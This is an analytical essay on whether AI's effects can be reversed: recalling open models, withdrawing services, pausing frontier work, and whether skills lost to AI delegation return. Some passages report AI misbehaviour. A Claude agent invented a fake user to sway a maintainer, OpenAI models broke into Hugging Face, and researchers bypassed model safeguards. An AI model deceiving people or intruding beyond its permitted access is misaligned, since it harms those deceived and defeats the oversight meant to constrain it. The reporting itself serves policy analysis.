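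"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will correct the way they use AI, as they did with cars and factories. It does not promise a return to life before AI. No industrial country gave up electricity after adopting it, and a later guide to the paper says that AI "is not going away". Accepting the argument may not comfort someone who mourns an older way of life.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is weaker for changes that powerful people could reverse but don't want to. Concentrated power tends to damage its usual remedies: elections, courts, a free press and independent regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen these institutions in advance, which is sensible, but this would prevent the harm rather than reverse it. They also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover an army of AI systems loyal to one ruler, perhaps the most important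 case for people who worry about permanent dictatorship.

Narayanan and Kapoor can argue only that physically irreversible harms are unlikely or preventable. If a cyberattack on a hospital kills a patient, better software may save later patients but won't bring that one back, and after human extinction there would be no one left to save. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers could wait for those measurements because the possible impact was seven years away, while Christiano thinks humanity may have less than three years in the case of AI.

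Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still expect limits outside the AI system to hold, because a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a bank can refuse it money, and a company can refuse it access to a network. But a system may get around such limits by deceiving the people who enforce them. The Claude agent that invented a second user to win over a software maintainer attempted this without first redesigning itself.

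## Whether AI can be halted or withdrawn

Stopping AI may mean any of four things: recalling a model that is already public, shutting down a service that a company runs on its own computers, erasing knowledge of a discovery, or preventing developers from building more capable systems. These differ enormously in difficulty. A company can switch off its chatbot in an afternoon, but its rivals will still know how to build one.

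### Recalling a released model

An open-weight model is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A one-gigabit connection can download it in a little over two hours. After that, the model runs without contacting its developer, who has no list of who has copies.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day after realising that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the model and soon put copies back online. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had little legal ground to object.

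People who download a model can also get around its safeguards, and no lab can then enforce them, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against the protected models of Anthropic, where the researchers work. Whichever company has the better safeguards, Anthropic can repair a hosted model for every user at once, whereas Zhipu can only publish a better version of its open model and hope that people switch to it.

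A government could still make an open model harder to use. The largest ones need expensive chips, and cloud companies would probably obey an order not to run them. Such an order would stop most businesses but few criminals and no foreign governments. It would also become less effective as small models improved. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from no more than a year earlier. American politicians debated a ban during the summer but have so far declined to impose one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

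Nobody can recall a model once it is released, so the decision that matters is whether to release it. But withholding a model limits access only until another developer publishes one as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how long that takes by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best current open model. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

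Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they do in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI, the British government's testing body, had found a slightly shorter gap for two earlier open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The older general estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

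| Estimate | Area | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

These estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap in cybersecurity grew during the autumn. AISI, using its own tests throughout, found that the gap had narrowed after standing at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The figures also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell further behind only because a month passed. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

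Restricting access to an AI model for a few months can help defenders. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, it gave access only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider strong at the same kind of work.

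But finding a flaw does not protect anybody until users install the repair, and the repair can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning people.

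### Withdrawing a hosted service

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users were very attached to GPT-4o because of its eager-to-please style. Paying subscribers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

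OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o, on 13 February 2026, succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so this figure may understate its popularity among the people who could choose it. After the withdrawal, developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and business customers kept it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

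The only obstacle to withdrawing GPT-4o in August had been angry customers. OpenAI overcame it by waiting six months and offering replacements that most people preferred. OpenAI presumably still has GPT-4o's parameters, so it could bring the model back.

Governments can order a withdrawal too. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

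Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic naturally wanted to show that the danger was small, but if its tests were sound, the government had withdrawn the service from all users while other models still offered the same ability. The suspension did lead to a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

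The best evidence on what users do after a withdrawal comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block increased, and so did the use of Tor, software that hides where a person is connecting from.

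Two working days is a very short period. In a later study of over 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists found that the ban slowed experienced programmers on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban therefore disrupted some people's work but did not severely harm Italian programming as a whole.

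That result may be a poor guide to the effects of a ban today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and most Italian programmers could still work as they had the previous autumn. Fable 5 was three days old. If hospitals and banks had relied on a service for ten years, its owner could switch it off just as quickly, but few governments would accept the consequences, so its adoption would be irreversible in the broad sense.

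### Forgetting a discovery

In July 2026 a group of cryptographers withdrew HAWK, their scheme for digital signatures, one day after learning that it was weak. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

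Cryptographers measure a key's strength as an exponent of two, so halving the strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. If breaking a key takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion, halving its strength leaves 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers could withdraw their proposal so quickly because nobody had deployed it. The knowledge of how to break it stayed public but did no harm. A scheme already in use takes much longer to replace. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method of producing digital fingerprints for files, was weaker than its designers had intended, but major web browsers kept trusting websites that relied on it until 2017.

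By December 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had found further weaknesses in cryptography. The companies told the US government, and said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but they announced no pause in the statement.

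Secrecy of this kind gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers learn what is wrong, but other people may make the same discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. It became known as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal its own work for another twenty years.

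AI probably shortens such delays. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, which many governments and criminal groups could afford. If open models reach comparable ability within a few months, anyone with that budget could repeat a search whose results a company had kept secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

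Some knowledge can disappear. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing a warhead depends partly on judgment that experts acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. If all the designers retired without training successors, later generations would have to reinvent part of the craft. Knowledge of how to build AI is much less likely to be lost this way, because researchers have published the main methods, thousands of people in several countries use them every day, and a beginner can learn them from a downloaded model.

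### Stopping further progress

AI research can slow down without any knowledge being lost, because a lab can stop training larger models. OpenAI did a little of this in 2026. After two of its models broke into Hugging Face, the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the more capable one, which it had never intended to release, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused parts of its work on frontier models, the most capable ones.

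The pause was narrow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and encrypting a model preserves it for later use. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Pachocki had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Notebookcheck reports that the letter eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Its signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to choose one later.

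AI labs say they need help because no company can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 2. Racing while the other lab slows is worth 4, and slowing while the other races is worth 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get by both slowing down. Promising to slow down does not help, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise. If an inspector could catch cheating at once, neither lab could race while the other slowed, so their choice would be between slowing together for 3 and racing together for 2.

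The puzzle describes the labs accurately only if they prefer a joint slowdown. The letter is some evidence that many of their staff do. It is weaker evidence about investors, who did not sign, and about Chinese developers, whose competition is one of the main reasons the labs hesitate to slow down.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the three claims behind the letter. It found good support for the first, that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. But IFP found conflicting evidence about whether automation has sped up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that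 progress had accelerated with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

The second claim is that automated research would be dangerous, and the third is that an option to pace it would help. IFP considers both plausible but hard to measure. It objects that "pacing" is vague and proposes an if-then rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or new uses for existing AI. This is closer to limiting the speed of progress than to halting it, and progress might still be much faster than it is today.

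Such a rule would need inspectors who could tell what a company was doing inside its data centres without learning its secrets. IFP wants the government and industry to jointly develop the technology for this and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the owner's help. Until such methods exist, governments could announce a joint slowdown but would struggle to confirm it was happening.

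IFP would also tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to lengthen America's lead and give it more time. That could make agreement harder, since China would be asked to open its data centres to a country that was trying to stop it from getting the chips to fill them. But a government with a larger lead could slow down for longer without an agreement and still stay ahead.

### What a limit would measure

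In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which was Pachocki's idea. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

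Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A model can get much better at writing software this way without getting any better at predicting text, so a lab that reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Christiano's worry about takeover concerns this kind of training, so a badly chosen limit might make AI more dangerous.

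Both companies seem to accept the idea of a limit, which is notable for two rivals, but they disagree about how to measure what it would restrict. A limit is therefore still far from usable, since it would be worthless without an agreed way to tell whether it had been exceeded.

### What made restraint last in the past

The nuclear precedent is more encouraging than people often assume. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute part of this success to the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons still took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

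Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. This is clearly right about released models, which anyone can copy, but less clearly right about training new frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could at least find such buildings. The bottleneck would weaken if researchers learned to train equally good models with far fewer chips, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single such breakthrough could undermine a policy that relied on this bottleneck.

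The nuclear treaty also had an easier aim in one respect, because it mostly kept weapons from countries that did not have them and let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. Controlling the pace of AI would require restraining those who lead its development.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did restrain the leaders. Governments have used it to phase out about 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country in the United Nations joined. Few companies made the chemicals, and the largest could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch.

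Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that levels of one banned chemical in the air were falling too slowly, which meant that somebody was making it again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped sharply. AI training methods can't be detected this way. AI also has no obvious substitute that would give its owners the same benefits without the danger. IFP's proposal to move computing power from risky research to new applications is perhaps the closest, because companies could keep making money while they waited.

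America's controls on encryption software in the 1990s had none of these advantages. The government was trying to stop the export of information that other people wanted and could easily copy. Protesters showed how easily by printing the source code of an encryption algorithm on a T-shirt. A modern AI model fits on a pocket-sized drive, so this is a good precedent for the difficulty of controlling open models, but a poor one for controlling giant data centres, which are too large to smuggle.

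People have also held back from technologies without any treaty. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, gives examples including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering and nuclear power. The restraint came mainly from public opposition, regulation and professional norms. Norms can also last after someone breaks them. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race to copy him followed.

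One objection is that these technologies were less tempting than AI. A country that cloned people would have gained very little by now. Grace replies that some of her examples would have been valuable, and that countries held back anyway. Nuclear power, for instance, could have replaced much of the coal we burn. But neither nuclear power nor gene editing seemed likely to give its owner a decisive lead over rivals within a few years, which many people in the AI industry expect from automated research.

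Her list also shows that lasting restraint can be a mistake. American regulators in effect prohibited human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some of those people might have lived if the rule had included a review date.

Another of Grace's examples most closely matches what the labs' employees now want. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on safety rules, and most of the research resumed after the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The halt covered only experiments the biologists had named, and they had said what would end it. It also came before there was an industry to protect. Genentech, the first big company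 to use the technique, was founded in 1976, whereas the labs that might pace AI research already have more than a billion users between them.

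## Whether skills and institutions recover once work is handed to AI

Switching off an AI system restores the old way of working only if people can still do the work. Italy's programmers still could when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there in 2023. Had they relied on it for years, they might have lost some of that ability, a loss researchers call deskilling. Most studies of deskilling test whether people get worse while they rely on a machine. Few researchers have measured how well people do after they go back to working without the machine, which would show whether the loss is reversible.

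### Evidence from students, doctors and pilots

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects maths learning among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some classes used a chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, others used a tutoring version designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. KQED reports that the researchers assigned classrooms at random and ran four 90-minute practice sessions, each followed by a test. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. When the students had to work alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss.

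This experiment is better evidence about failing to learn a skill than about losing one. The students with the ordinary chatbot learned less from their practice, but the experiment did not show that they forgot maths they had already mastered, and it did not test whether they later caught up. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use these tools as a crutch might never build the skills they need to use them well.

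The best-known evidence that experts lose skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish clinics that began using such a tool on some days in late 2021. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

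The cause of the fall is uncertain because other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find.

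Another figure suggests that deskilling was not the only change. Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved alone in the first. Deskilling alone could explain this only if the doctors had lost more skill than the tool made up for. The study also cannot show whether they would have regained their skill, because they kept using AI for about half of their examinations.

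*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

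Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the doctors may never have lost any skill, since nobody tested them without AI during the middle phase. The trial results also don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, they are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so what they learned during the trial could hide a small loss.

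Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the main flight automation off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while automation flew the plane.

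This agrees with a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at remembering procedures. American rules reflect the difference. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but they lose the right to fly by instruments alone after six months. Casner's team tested each pilot on a single day and retrained nobody, so it could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost or how quickly they could regain it.

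### A model in which lost skills almost never return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a much stronger claim. They write that a society that delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. Their argument rests on an equation for how fast skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery. D is the share of the work they delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. Everything before the minus sign describes learning:

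- **α** is the speed of learning.
- **(H + ε)** makes learning easier for people who already have some skill. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people with no skill start again from teaching or training.
- **(1 − H)** slows learning as people approach mastery.
- **(1 − D)** is the share of the work that people still do themselves, which is their only practice.

The last term, βHD, describes forgetting. People forget faster if they delegate more, and they can forget only what they know. A second equation describes delegation, which grows when AI is better than people at the work and when other people are delegating.

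If people delegate everything, D is 1, the learning term disappears, and skill decays exponentially. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues estimate β at 0.02 a week, so 12 weeks of full delegation leave e<sup>−0.24</sup>, or about 79%, of the original skill. They chose β to match the 21% fall in Poland. But the Polish doctors used AI for only about half of their examinations. If the equation is right, full delegation would make them forget nearly twice as fast.

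If somebody then takes the AI away, D is 0 and forgetting stops. Skill follows an S-shaped curve known as the logistic, growing slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near mastery. Solving the equation gives the time needed to go from no skill to half of full mastery:

t = [ln(1/ε) + ln(1 + 2ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, or about 92 units at the α of 0.05 used in the paper's simulations. Park and colleagues instead use 1/(αε), which gives 2,000 units. They appear to have treated the slow start as typical of the whole recovery. Even if skill kept growing at its initial rate, it would reach the halfway point after 1,000 units.

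Another part of their paper contradicts the larger figure. When they test different values of ε, they report a recovery time of 77.8 units for an ε of 0.01, which is almost exactly what the equation gives if people start with 1% of full skill.

They also write that recovery is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss. But with their baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, a fully delegated skill takes about 154 time units to fall from 100% to 1%, and practice without AI would then restore it to 90% in about 121.

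The claim that recovery would take centuries seems to combine a slow rate of learning from one skill with a fast rate of forgetting from another. When Park and colleagues fitted their equation to school maths scores, they got a learning rate (α) of 0.013 and a forgetting rate (β) of 0.004, apparently per year. At those rates, going from nothing to half of full skill would take about 350 years, but people who delegated everything for ten years would still have 96% of their skill. At the forgetting rate from the colonoscopy data, ten years of full delegation would destroy nearly all of the skill, but people who learned at 0.05 a week would be halfway back in under two years. The paper's claim would hold only for a skill that people forgot in months and relearned over centuries, and none of the paper's evidence comes from such a skill.

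A more believable trap in the model arises if the AI remains available. People who have lost their skill then have good reason to keep delegating, because the AI is now much better than they are. Without practice, their skill never grows. They could recover it if they stopped delegating, but they may never choose to. This kind of irreversibility depends on what people are willing to do.

### The threshold and the 20% practice rule

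The "paradox" in the title of Park and colleagues' paper is that better AI can leave people much less capable. They simulated 100 people using AI of varying ability, measured as a fraction of expert performance. When the AI scored below 0.80, the simulated people kept more than 80% of full skill. At 0.85 they kept 59%, and at 0.90 only 16%. Park and colleagues therefore put a critical threshold at around 0.85.

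In the paper's table, GPT-4 had already reached an average of 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. If the threshold is real, the world crossed it more than three years ago. This does not refute the model, because the length of the simulation's time steps is not specified, but it is too late to use the threshold as a warning. The threshold also depends on random variation in the simulation. Without that variation, the tipping point is 1, where AI matches experts completely.

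The evidence behind the model is thin. For each of four areas, including colonoscopy and flying, Park and colleagues had one measured decline and chose one forgetting rate to reproduce it. They could have matched any decline this way, and they acknowledge that such a fit has "zero degrees of freedom".

The figure for pilots is especially doubtful. They say that 38% of pilots failed basic tasks, but the study they cite, Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), examined what pilots think about while using automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, its 18 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York and reported their thoughts. The separate study of flying skills does contain a figure of 38%, but that is the share of speed targets pilots missed during an aborted landing with some automation still on. With less automation, they missed only 6%.

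Park and colleagues' largest test uses maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The equation fits these scores well, and scores fell more steeply in countries where more people used the internet. But using the internet is very different from handing your maths to a machine, and the data end before chatbots became common. The researchers say they cannot establish what caused the decline, and that nobody has yet tested their hypothesised threshold or their prediction about recovery.

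They recommend that people do 20% of their work without AI, or one day in a five-day week. In the simulation, this left people with 31% of full mastery, compared with 16% if they did nothing. That is a 92% gain, but from a low base. To keep just over half of full mastery, people had to work without AI 40% of the time.

How much practice people need depends on how fast they learn compared with how fast they forget. If learning is ten times faster than forgetting, people who do 20% of the work themselves keep about 60% of the skill in the long run. With the simulation's own rates, 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting, the equation implies they would keep less than 1%. The simulation probably gives a higher figure because AI can do only about 70% of tasks in it and it stops after 200 steps. Practice helps in every case, but there is no good reason to think 20% is the right amount for any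 particular job.

### Why people might keep delegating

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur explained how people can get stuck with one technology even if another is better. In his model, a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because users learn from one another and widely owned products are more likely to work together.

Suppose firms choose one after another between two accounting programs, X and Y. Half of the firms value X at 10 and Y at 8, and the other half value X at 8 and Y at 10. Each earlier buyer of a program adds 0.1 to its value, because more accountants know how to use it. At first, every firm buys its favourite. If X gets more than 20 buyers ahead of Y, its lead adds more than 2 points, so even firms that would otherwise prefer Y choose X. The same is true for Y if it takes the lead. If the two kinds of firm arrive in random order, one program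 will eventually get this far ahead, after 441 purchases on average, and every later firm will choose it. Nobody can predict which program it will be.

Now suppose X leads by 100 buyers when Y's developer makes Y worth 3 points more to every firm. All the firms would be better off if they moved to Y together. But X's lead is worth 10 points, so each new buyer still chooses X.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends this model to the choice between checking an AI system's work and accepting it by default. The value to each user of accepting it is:

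U = P(n)/C + rn

P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and n is the number of users who do the same. The last term, rn, comes from Arthur and is the benefit of doing what others do. Hila adds that quality falls once n passes some threshold, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to catch them.

To see how this could go wrong, suppose there are 100 firms and r is 0.02. A firm that checks the AI's work gets a quality of 10 for 2 units of effort. A firm that accepts it unchecked gets a quality of 9 for 1 unit, but that quality falls by 0.1 for every accepting firm beyond the fiftieth. The table gives the value to a single firm.

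| | The other 99 check | The other 99 accept |
|---|---|---|
| This firm checks | 7 | 5.02 |
| This firm accepts | 9.02 | 6 |

Each firm does better by accepting work unchecked, whatever the others do, so all 100 accept it and get 6 points each, although they would each get 7 if they all checked. The AI labs face the same kind of problem when they consider slowing down. Hila argues that institutions can help by changing the incentives. In this case, if clients imposed a 4-point penalty for unchecked work, each firm would do better by checking, however many others didn't.

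Deskilling could make this trap worse. Hila notes that checking takes more effort for people who know less about the subject, so people who lose their expertise have even more reason to accept the AI's output without checking it.

Hila offers no data, and the conclusion depends on quality falling as more people delegate. AI systems are improving, and if they do so faster than errors build up, the firms that accept their work will have made the right choice. Hila expects some people to keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the subject. Even a society that had settled into delegation might abandon it if the errors became bad enough.

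### What an organisation loses besides skill

Some deskilling may be worth accepting. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths can give more attention to other parts of the examination. They think this reliance becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Park and colleagues modelled a similar trade-off, in which people spend the time they save on a second skill. Total skill rose slightly, but only until AI became good at the second skill too.

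A doctor who stops using AI can still ask colleagues and examine patients, but an organisation that has replaced a whole department may have neither the people who did the work nor a record of how they did it. The United States faced this problem in the 2000s, when it needed more of a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s and now needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

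Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, after delays and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs. They found that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The first makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even careful records might have left it out. An organisation that uses AI can easily store everything the system produces, but those records may not help future staff much if they need to know why an experienced person would have rejected some of it.

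Lost training routes can take the longest to repair, because a shortage of experts may appear years after an organisation stops hiring beginners. Suppose an engineering firm has 40 senior engineers, each of whom trains for ten years and then stays for 25. The firm hires enough trainees to replace those who leave, then stops because AI can do the trainees' work. For ten years the number of senior engineers stays the same, because the existing trainees keep qualifying. After that, the firm loses 1.6 senior engineers a year. If it notices after another five years and starts hiring again at once, only 16 senior engineers will be left when the new trainees qualify ten years later.

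The firm may also struggle to train anybody with so few teachers. Park and colleagues represent the loss of institutions such as training programmes by lowering ε, the ability to start again from nothing. In their equation, cutting ε to a hundredth of its usual value only doubles the recovery time. But losing teachers would probably slow all later learning too, which means lowering α, and halving α doubles the recovery time by itself. Their model may therefore underestimate how long an organisation that has lost its teachers takes to recover, though it may overestimate the time for a person who has stopped practising.

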